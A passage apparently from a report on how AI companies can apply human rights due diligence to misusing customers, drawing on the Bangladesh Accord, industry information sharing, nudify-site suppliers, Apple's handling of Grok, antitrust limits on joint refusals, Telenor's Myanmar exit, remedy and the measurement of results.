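If a factory still refused after formal warnings, every member had to stop buying from it. The Accord had cut off 96 factories by 2018, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*. A factory could not expect another member to replace the lost orders, and it knew that the brands' contract required them to carry out the threat.

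A brand that broke its promises could face binding arbitration, and courts in its home country could enforce the decision. The global union federations IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands in 2016. Both brands settled, and in January 2018 one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories.

By October 2018 the inspectors had found more than 122,000 safety violations, and factories had fixed 90% of the hazards from the first round of inspections, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020). More than 470 factories had finished every repair. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which helped create the Accord, reports that more than 1.7 million workers took part in the Accord's safety training.

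Progress was slow at first. NYU Stern (2017) found that after four years, only 79 factories in the Accord and a rival scheme combined had passed their final inspections. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* acknowledged that hundreds of factories still had not completed their repairs more than a decade after the collapse. The current agreement expires on 31 December 2026 unless the brands and unions renew it.

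The Accord also leaves out much of the industry. Its engineers check spinning mills and dyeing plants only if they share a building or compound with a covered clothing factory. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Keep all workers safe* recorded around 50 incidents at mills, warehouses and similar sites in Bangladesh between 2021 and 2025, which the group considers a conservative count.

Factories outside the brands' schemes did much worse. Devex reported that in early 2018 the government was responsible for 754 of them, and only 14% of those had fixed more than half of their problems. The comparison favours the Accord, but factories that sell to large foreign brands may also have had more money for repairs.

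It is harder to tell which features led to the repairs. A group of mainly American companies, including Gap, had formed the rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, and unions were not parties to its contract. The Alliance's repair rate was 93%, about the same as the Accord's, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. The Alliance also cut off 168 factories. Joint inspection and joint refusal may therefore explain more of the repairs than the unions' right to arbitration does, although competition from the stricter Accord may have pushed the Alliance to do more.

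### An experiment with safety committees

Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, tested one kind of joint pressure more rigorously in *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (2020). Bangladeshi law requires factories to have committees in which workers and managers deal with safety together, but many factories ignored this rule. Boudreau studied 84 factories that supplied members of the Alliance. The Alliance enforced the rule at 41 of them, chosen at random, and the other 43 served as a comparison.

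Enforcement significantly improved compliance with the law. It also improved indicators of safety, including physical conditions and awareness of hazards. The effect on safety was small but statistically significant, according to VoxDev's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*. Boudreau found no sign that enforcement made the factories much less efficient.

All of the gains came from factories with better management. Badly managed factories did not become safer or more compliant, and their workers' job satisfaction fell. A supplier that orders a customer to set up an ethics board should expect the results to depend on management in a similar way. A well-run company may use the board to find problems, while a chaotic one may only hold meetings and keep minutes.

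The experiment is a limited guide to AI. It measured signs of safety rather than deaths, which are too rare to compare across 84 factories. It also compared factories under pressure from a group of buyers with factories under no such pressure, so it can't show how much less a single buyer would have achieved.

### Sharing warnings between AI companies

AI companies share information about threats, but they have nothing like the Accord's duty to act on it. The nearest equivalents are the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, and Lantern, a programme against child sexual exploitation run by the Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies.

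| Feature | Bangladesh Accord | Frontier Model Forum | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to act on a finding | Yes, enforceable by arbitration | None published | None; each company decides |
| Who verifies the facts | Independent engineers | The companies | The companies |
| What the public sees | A report on each named factory | General descriptions | Yearly totals |
| Role of the people at risk | Unions share control | None in the membership | None in the membership |

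The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

- flaws, such as a way around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as the methods of people who try to break into or manipulate a model;
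- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

A member may use what it learns only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or detecting attackers. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at its members, but it gives no figures. The categories are narrow, so a lab that caught the debt collector would probably have no reason to mention it to the Forum.

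The membership is also narrow. SpaceXAI and smaller companies are not members, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A customer that all six members reject could therefore still use SpaceXAI's Grok. The Forum wants to extend the scheme to other frontier companies.

Lantern is older, and its members share much more. When one company finds abuse, it can upload a signal, such as a web address, a fingerprint of an image (a hash), or account details. Other members check their own services for matches, investigate any they find, and decide what to do. In 2025, 31 companies, including three financial institutions, shared 983,602 signals, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

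Almost all of these signals identified content rather than customers. Web addresses and hashes made up 96% of the total, keywords and AI prompts 3%, and account information less than 1%. A lab that wants to warn others about a customer needs account information, which is also the most sensitive for privacy.

The signals led companies to act against 31,504 accounts in 2025, compared with 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The drop is surprising because participation had grown. It could reflect less abuse, slower reviews or a different mix of signals, but the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Eight companies had joined but were not yet contributing regularly, including Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of the world's websites.

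### The companies behind "nudify" sites

In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos examined 85 websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes for Indicator, a publication about online deception. Based on the sites' source code, Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, or 73%. Users could sign in to 53 of the sites with a Google account. Some sites took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary.

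So a few companies could have made most of these sites slower, less convenient or harder to pay for. Months later, many of the sites still used these companies' services. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported that traffic to ten leading sites rose 4% in the six months to October 2025, and that five of the top sites used Cloudflare. Meta had also run at least 9,156 advertisements for such tools since 10 September.

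The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a larger survey, found 181 sites with a total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month. It concluded that the sites relied on highly concentrated infrastructure and that a smaller number of connected operators often ran them. Some sites displayed the logos of familiar payment companies but sent the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so a payment company may not know it is helping them.

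An operator can move a site within days if one host drops it, but if the main hosts, sign-in services and payment companies all drop it in the same week, the operator has to replace them all at once while customers leave. The operator could still find an obscure host and take only cryptocurrency, but half of the traffic to the ten largest sites came from people who went straight to the address, and many of them may not bother to follow a site elsewhere or buy cryptocurrency to pay.

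Apple's and Google's app stores show that large companies can act when they choose to. In March 2026 the Institute's researchers easily found nudify apps on both stores. By June the same searches no longer brought them up. Senators and campaigners had been pressing both companies for months.

### Apple's threat to remove Grok

In January 2026 people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children on the social network X. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores (Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Neither company did so, and Apple said little in public.

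Apple told senators in a letter, which NBC News obtained in April, that it had threatened to remove Grok from the App Store. It had found both X and Grok in breach of its rules and asked their developers for a plan to improve moderation, 9to5Mac reported. Apple rejected the first update because the changes were too small. In the next round, it decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not, according to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). It accepted Grok only after further changes.

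Apple's handling of Grok is a good example of a corrective plan with a real test at the end. Apple could credibly threaten to remove the app because it controls what most iPhone users can install, and it kept that option open while xAI made changes. But after a removal, people who had already installed Grok could have kept using it, and Grok also had a website. Governments were also pressuring xAI at the time, so it is uncertain how much Apple affected the outcome.

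Apple's secrecy also wasted some of its leverage. If Apple had published the changes it required, Google would have known what to demand, and outsiders could have checked whether Grok complied. There is no comparable public account of what Google did. X had limited Grok's image tool on its network to paying subscribers, whose payments were handled by card networks and payment processors, but none of those companies is known to have restricted X or xAI over the images.

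### What competition law allows

Companies that compete with each other can't freely agree on whom to serve, because competition law exists partly to stop a few large sellers from deciding together who may do business. The legal risk grows as they move from sharing facts to acting together.

| Joint step | Safer form | What makes it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Shared warning | Facts about the abuse, with each company free to decide | Including prices, volumes or plans for the account |
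| Common standard | Open to all, voluntary, no stricter than safety requires | Rules that only the largest companies can afford to meet |
| Joint refusal | Each company applies its own published policy | A promise to each other not to serve a named customer |

Sharing warnings is probably lawful in the United States if companies do it carefully. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Congress passed a similar protection the next year, but it does not cover most AI risks. In late 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors, and they were still revising them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

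This uncertainty makes company lawyers cautious. According to Just Security, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. The article's writers advised on a bill to change the law, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but Meserole's account is specific.

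Under European guidelines from 2023, competitors may generally set up a database of suppliers or distributors with good or bad records on matters such as labour rights, provided they don't oblige each other to deal with or avoid anyone listed. A database of customers that misuse AI could follow the same model, though privacy law would limit the information it could hold about individuals.

Common standards are usually lawful too, but regulators and smaller companies have reason to watch them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three labs plan by early 2027 to set up a standards body without government oversight. If that body required every lab to employ a large team to check customers, a start-up might have to leave the market even if none of its customers were dangerous.

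A joint refusal to deal carries the most legal risk. In 1941, the US Supreme Court ruled against American dress designers who had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. It held that the designers could not combine to police copying themselves, even if the copying was unlawful. Courts have since become more willing to weigh the good and bad effects of a boycott, but they are most suspicious of boycotts by companies that dominate their market, as the largest labs and clouds do.

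Safety is not an automatic defence either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case to argue that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition. Most of the experts opposed a special exemption for AI but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

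In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would create an exemption. The bill would let companies share information about six kinds of security risk, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over an AI system. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release or use of AI because of these risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. In court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security.

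Unlike the protection for sharing information, the protection for agreed limits does not exclude boycotts, so it might cover a joint refusal to serve a customer building a cyberweapon. It would not cover a joint refusal to serve the debt collector or a nudify site, because neither falls under any of the six risks.

The labs weakened their case for an exemption by tying it to a much larger request. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly discussed coordinating the pace of AI development. The consumers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements and does not claim that their safety concerns are fake.

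Officials were also unsympathetic. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in seeking both more regulation and an antitrust shield (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A warning about a fraud ring affects almost no one outside the ring, unlike a pact to slow down, which would limit what every customer can buy. Labs would therefore do better to ask for clear rules on warnings first.

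### The danger of private censorship

Joint refusal gives a few companies power that no one elected them to hold. Someone banned by one lab can go to another, but if every lab bans them, they could lose access to tools that many employers now expect people to use, perhaps without learning who accused them.

Payment companies have already shown how this can happen. In July 2025 the games website Itch.io hid all of its adult games from search after payment companies objected to some of the content. Many of the games were lawful, but their makers had no contract with the payment companies and could not appeal to them. Campaigners had pressed the payment companies to act, and a government could do the same. The Pentagon's attempt to cut Anthropic off from defence contractors suggests that officials might also want a say in who goes on a shared blacklist.

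Mistakes are also more serious when companies share them. Suppose each of five labs has a 5% chance of wrongly banning a particular innocent customer. If they review the case separately and their errors are independent, the chance that all five ban the customer is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. If four labs copy the first one's decision, the chance is 5%. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because the labs would look at much of the same evidence, but separate reviews still protect people.

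BSR, which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that laws could pressure members to act on every signal they receive, or lead them to do so automatically. Lantern's members may not accept signals directly from governments, and they must disclose within 14 days any government attempt to influence or access the database. BSR also cautioned that too much openness could help abusers manipulate the system, and suggested showing some details only to selected outsiders.

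A scheme for sharing warnings about AI customers would first need published criteria. These should cover serious conduct, such as sexual deepfakes or fraud, and exclude political views. A warning should include the evidence and an expiry date, and the company that receives it should make its own decision. The customer should get a summary and a chance to reply, unless telling them would endanger someone.

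A successful appeal needs to correct the record at every lab that received the warning. If the debt collector proved that a competitor had forged the messages, a correction at one lab would do little good while the other four kept the old file. An independent panel could order all five to correct it, if the labs had agreed in advance to obey. The panel should include people who represent victims and people who defend civil liberties, because the companies' own staff may worry more about bad publicity than about victims or civil liberties.

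Outside oversight would be weak under the Senate bill as written. It would keep companies' notices to the Justice Department secret, so a customer might never learn that its suppliers had agreed to restrict it. After a few months, the department could publish a summary giving the reason for the restriction and the number of customers affected, without revealing how the companies detected the threat.

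Nudify sites would be a good place to try a stronger scheme. The EU has banned the tools, the harm is severe, and the researchers have already identified many of the suppliers. Hosts, sign-in services and payment companies could each adopt a public rule against serving them, and pay an independent body to test suspected sites and publish the results. Each company would promise this body, not its competitors, that it would review a confirmed report within 48 hours and explain any decision to keep serving the site. If a company ignored the reports, victims' groups could take it to arbitration, as the unions did with the clothing brands.

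## Ending a relationship, repairing harm and reporting results

A customer may carry on with a harmful practice after warnings, restrictions and pressure from several suppliers at once. The supplier then has to consider disengagement, which means ending the relationship because of the harm, with attention to the harm that leaving may do. Principle 19 sets out what to weigh, and a company can work through it as four questions:

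1. Has the company used its leverage, and can it still get more? The OECD considers staying often preferable while there is a realistic prospect of improvement.
2. How severe is the harm? The OECD accepts severity alone as a reason to leave.
3. How crucial is the relationship to the company? If the company can't get an essential product elsewhere, it may need longer to leave.
4. Who would be hurt if the company left? The answer affects how it should leave, and sometimes whether it should.

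The debt collector is an easy case. If it has ignored a corrective plan and no other supplier can influence it, the lab should end the relationship, because false threats are frightening people into paying and hardly anyone would suffer if the collector's software stopped. A hospital group that misuses a model is a harder case. The relationship is not crucial to the lab, which could easily do without the hospitals' money, but patients might be harmed if the model stopped overnight.

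### When a company cannot leave

The OECD's 2026 guidance acknowledges that disengagement may sometimes be impossible in AI, and says that its full effects there need more research.

A company that can't end a business relationship should report the situation internally, keep monitoring the other party, and reconsider its decision when circumstances change. The OECD suggests keeping a database of what the company learns. It adds that the company may benefit from explaining publicly why it is staying, how this fits its policies, what it is doing to reduce the harm, and how it will monitor the relationship.

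For a lab that rents chips from a polluting data centre, this could mean publishing the exhaust tests it has asked for and the next date it can leave. The weakness of the advice is that the public explanation is optional, and a company with an embarrassing supplier has little reason to give one. A company should also say exactly what it means by "impossible", because a lab that can't move its work this year may still be able to place its next order elsewhere.

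### Telenor's exit from Myanmar

Telenor, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025) describes in detail what followed.

The junta wanted customers' past records, which can show whom people called and where they were. It also wanted Telenor to turn on equipment for intercepting calls and messages as they happened. Telenor had bought, installed and tested this equipment under earlier governments, but says it never turned it on. Turning it on would have endangered customers and breached sanctions.

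After the coup, Telenor complied with every request for past data. It received 153 such requests in 2021, up from 97 in 2020, and a single request could cover many people. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that the data covered about 1,300 customers, and Telenor did not dispute the figure when the contact point asked for its comments. Telenor says its employees in Myanmar risked prison, torture or death if they disobeyed.

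The company considered giving back its licence, shutting down the network, or selling the business. It decided a sale would do the least harm because customers, hospitals and banks would stay connected. In July 2021 it announced a sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million, and argued that this would keep an operator independent of the regime.

By November it was public knowledge that the junta would insist on a local majority owner. M1's eventual partner was Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar group with well-known ties to the military. Telenor ran an integrity check on the group but still saw the sale as its only option, and completed it on 25 March 2022. As far as the contact point knew, the contract did not require the buyer to adopt any human rights policies. M1 had said only that it aimed to continue Telenor's work.

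Telenor's customer records went to the new owners. The company had considered deleting them, but its data centre was in an area under martial law. Deletion would have been slow, and the army would probably have noticed before it was finished. The sale also included the interception equipment. A 2024 study that Telenor funded advised people to assume that interception was likely active on the networks of all four mobile operators.

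Telenor's exit therefore ended its own part in the handovers but left its former customers in danger. The contact point accepted that any new owner would have had to obey the junta's orders. But an owner close to the junta was more likely to help it willingly, and had no reason to warn the people the junta was looking for.

### The complaint and the court cases

SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, complained to the contact point in July 2021 on behalf of 474 Myanmar civil society groups. Telenor's sale was eight months from completion, so there was time to change it. In December the complainants asked whether they could be confident that no customer data would be transferred during the proceedings, but Telenor had asked to postpone formal mediation for the safety of its staff. Mediation began in June 2022, after the new owners had received the data.

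The two sides agreed on the 2024 study and on exploring a fund to help people in Myanmar protect themselves online. They could not agree on what the fund should do. The complainants asked Telenor for $180 million, or $10 per former customer, which was more than the sale price. Telenor wanted the fund only to raise awareness of digital risks. The mediation ended in 2024 without a full agreement.

The contact point published its conclusions in December 2025. It agreed that Telenor had to protect its employees, but found that Telenor should not have always put them first without weighing the risks to customers. It also found that Telenor should have reassessed the sale once it knew about the local owner, required more of the buyer by contract, and helped customers in danger protect their data. Telenor had no exit plan before the coup. The contact point recommended that Telenor help set up and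 finance the fund, but it could not order compensation.

In *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale*, SOMO presented this as confirmation of its complaint. Telenor (2025) disagreed with several of the conclusions. The contact point's judgment about employees is the most open to dispute, because Telenor did not share its security assessments. The contact point did not decide whether the data had led to any particular arrest or death, but it thought the records could have been one contributing factor.

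The finding about planning has stronger support. Once the army controlled the area around the data centre, Telenor had no safe way to protect its customers. Before the coup, it could have looked for ways to store less data and taught customers how to avoid surveillance, at no risk to its staff.

In September 2026, Norwegian police charged Telenor on suspicion of aiding crimes against humanity by repeatedly giving the regime customer data, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Myanmar-saken*. In Norway, such a charge makes a company a formal suspect and comes before any decision to prosecute. A second charge concerns Telenor's exit, because the sale included sanctioned surveillance equipment and the foreign ministry had not approved it. Telenor says in *Investigation and charges in the Myanmar case* that it found it had "no real choice".

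The same month, a Norwegian court allowed a class action against Telenor by at least 1,253 people, who want about €9,000 each, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. Telenor denies owing them compensation and has appealed the decision, according to Cedar News' *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* (2026).

### Planning the end of an AI contract

An AI supplier should plan its exit before it signs a contract. The plan should cover notice, data, and whatever will keep running after the supplier leaves.

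When a lab ends a customer's service, each extra week of notice is worth giving only if it prevents more harm to the people who rely on the service than it allows the customer to do to others. The lab can often avoid this trade-off by ending the harmful use first. Suppose a hospital group uses one model to sort urgent scans and another to find excuses for turning away patients who can't pay. The lab can switch off the second at once and keep the first running until doctors have tested a replacement. It should also tell the doctors about the deadline directly, since managers might hide it to avoid being asked why the service is ending.

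Customer data is more difficult to handle because both returning and deleting it can do harm. A hospital needs its patients' records back, and the lab should then delete its own copies. But if the customer is a security agency that has stored recordings of civilians' calls, returning the files lets it resume the surveillance elsewhere, and deleting them could destroy evidence that victims need in court. A supplier could ask a court or regulator what to do. For the debt collector, the lab should keep the messages that debtors might need to claim their money back and delete the rest.

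A lab that leaves a country by selling its local business or handing its customers to a reseller may give the buyer or reseller years of private conversations and the software for searching them. The sale contract should let the lab withdraw if the buyer's ownership changes before the sale closes. The lab should also consider deleting old conversations before it starts looking for a buyer.

A customer may be able to keep using a customised model after its contract with the lab ends. Suppose a police force has trained a lab's model further on arrest records to rank suspects. If the lab hosts the model, the lab can turn it off and delete it. If the model runs on the force's own machines, the force may keep using it, but the lab will no longer update it or correct the errors that officers find. The contract could require the force to delete the model when the contract ends and let an outside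 inspector confirm the deletion, so that refusing would at least be a breach.

An immediate cutoff is right when the harm is severe, continued service adds to it, and few people depend on the service for anything else. A site that makes sexual images of real women and a customer building a weapon both meet all three conditions.

### Who owes remedy, and to whom

Principle 22 requires remedy only from companies that cause or contribute to a harm, and victims can wait years while companies argue about whether they contributed to it or were only linked to it. In the Telenor case, the contact point did not decide exactly which applied to the company. It asked Telenor to help in proportion to its part in the harm, as Telenor had already agreed in general terms. That was practical, but it left room for Telenor and the complainants to disagree about the amount.

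A lab that is only linked to the harm will usually find it harder to press the customer for remedy after ending the relationship. If possible, it should get the debt collector to agree to refund debtors before it closes the account. The contract could also keep the duty to pay in force after termination.

The OECD lists five forms of remedy. The table applies them to two people who may never have heard of the lab.

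| Form | Someone who paid because of a false threat of arrest | Woman in a fake nude image |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Refund of the payment | Deletion of the image and of any copies the companies can reach |
| Compensation | Bank charges and lost earnings | Lost work and the cost of finding copies |
| Rehabilitation | Free debt and legal advice | Counselling |
| Satisfaction | Written admission that the threat was false | Public acknowledgement and apology, if she wants one |
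| Guarantee of non-repetition | Independent checks of the collector's messages | Removal of the feature that made the image |

People can get a remedy only if they have somewhere to complain. The OECD recommends that AI companies let users and other affected people report problems and challenge a system's results. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of harmful output and let banned customers appeal. These channels help the labs enforce their rules, but neither lab is known to offer a way for third parties harmed by a customer to seek compensation. Microsoft told shareholders about a new Trusted Technology Review portal in its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025), but that portal is for employees to raise concerns.

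Telenor's experience shows why a hotline alone may not be enough. According to the complainants, former employees in Myanmar were afraid to use the company's hotline because the auditor who would interview them worked for Telenor and reported to its board. Telenor offered pseudonyms, encrypted calls and meetings in Thailand. The complainants offered anonymous written accounts instead, but said Telenor insisted on interviews.

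Someone who suspects that a government is watching them through an AI product would also be afraid to write to the company that supplies it. Labs could pay an independent organisation to receive such complaints and pass them on without identifying details. The organisation should accept complaints from people who don't know which model was involved, answer each one by a fixed date, and have the power to recommend payment.

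### How to tell whether leverage worked

Principle 20 calls for companies to track their responses with both numbers and descriptions, and to ask the people affected. A count of banned accounts leaves out the views of those people and is a poor measure of a lab's response. It can rise because the lab catches more abuse, because there is more abuse to catch, or because one person keeps opening new accounts.

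| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | How often the lab enforced its rules | One person may account for dozens of bans |
| Repeat abuse | Whether customers went back to the practice | Weak detection makes the figure look better |
| Time to detection | How long the harm went on before the lab knew | It leaves out abuse that nobody found |
| Share of serious cases the lab found first | Whether monitoring works without journalists | The lab decides which cases count as serious |
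| Change in the customer's conduct | Whether people are safer | It takes outside tests or access to the customer |

Suppose a lab confronts 200 customers about misuse. Over the next 90 days its detector catches 10 of them doing it again, so the lab could report that 95% did not reoffend. It then investigates all 200 more thoroughly, with these results:

- 90 have stopped the practice;
- 40 are still doing it, including the 10 the detector caught;
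- 50 have moved to another supplier;
- 20 can't be classified for lack of evidence.

The lab can now say that at least 90 of the 200, or 45%, changed their conduct. If all the unclear cases and all the customers who left also stopped, the figure would be 160, or 80%. The true figure is between 45% and 80%, well below 95%. Most labs couldn't investigate every customer this closely, but they could do so for a random sample.

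Even the 45% may overstate the effect of the lab's pressure, because some customers would have stopped anyway. For minor violations, the lab could randomly send some customers a standard reminder and others a corrective plan with a deadline. If 30% of the first group and 45% of the second stopped, the plan would have raised the share who stopped by about 15 percentage points. The lab shouldn't run this experiment on severe harm, because every such case calls for its best method.

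Readers can learn little about results of this kind from published rankings. The best-known ranking of AI developers, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, is produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities and scores companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers found that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models and the effects of that use, which outsiders need to know to judge leverage. A high score shows only that a company publishes information, and that information could describe a failure.

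An older ranking, a 2023 benchmark of 150 technology companies cited by the OECD, measured even less. It found that 47 had published AI principles, 14 of them after investors pressed them to, but principles don't show how a company's customers behave.

### Microsoft's shareholders ask for evidence

In July 2025, a group of Microsoft shareholders with more than $80 million in shares proposed that the company publish a report on how effectively it prevents, finds and deals with customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. Their briefing, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, argued that journalists, not Microsoft's own checks, had uncovered the misuse.

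The best-known example was the Israeli military's storage of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The briefing also cited Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company implicated in the repression of Uyghurs. It had registered for Azure in 2018 through a self-service portal, which Microsoft closed in 2021. Microsoft had hired the law firm Foley Hoag to assess its work for US police and immigration agencies, and in 2023 the firm recommended that Microsoft consider a similar review of its military contracts. The investors found no public confirmation that Microsoft had carried one out.

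Microsoft's board opposed the proposal, as did JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. ADL (2025) described the proposal as aligned with the movement to boycott Israel. The proposal covered Microsoft's customers in general, although the investors' main example was Israel's military. GeekWire reported that, of the two main firms that advise shareholders on votes, ISS supported the proposal and Glass Lewis opposed it.

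| Proposal | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on human rights due diligence | December 2025 | 26.34% in favour; rejected |
| Report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records | December 2025 | 27.48% in favour; rejected |
| Report on human rights due diligence, second attempt | 8 December 2026 | Vote still to come |

The 2025 figures come from Microsoft. Even a majority would not have forced it to act, because the proposals only requested reports. Still, about a quarter of the votes is a lot for a proposal that the board opposed. Microsoft had announced extra due diligence steps a month before the vote, but journalists and employees were also pressing it, so the investors can't take sole credit for the change.

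The 56 filers supporting the 2026 proposal hold shares worth more than $300 million, nearly four times as much as the year before but only about 0.01% of the company. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticises Microsoft's June summary of its Israel investigation for not mentioning remedy and for promising improvements without deadlines. Under Principle 21, a company should publish enough for outsiders to judge whether its response to a harm was adequate, but the summary doesn't include enough to do so.

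The US financial regulator is moving to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, but Microsoft has agreed to preserve the right to file them through 2027, so its investors can keep asking for a report until then (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). If Microsoft publishes one, the most useful figures would be the share of serious misuse it found before anyone outside did and the number of customers whose conduct it checked after restricting them.
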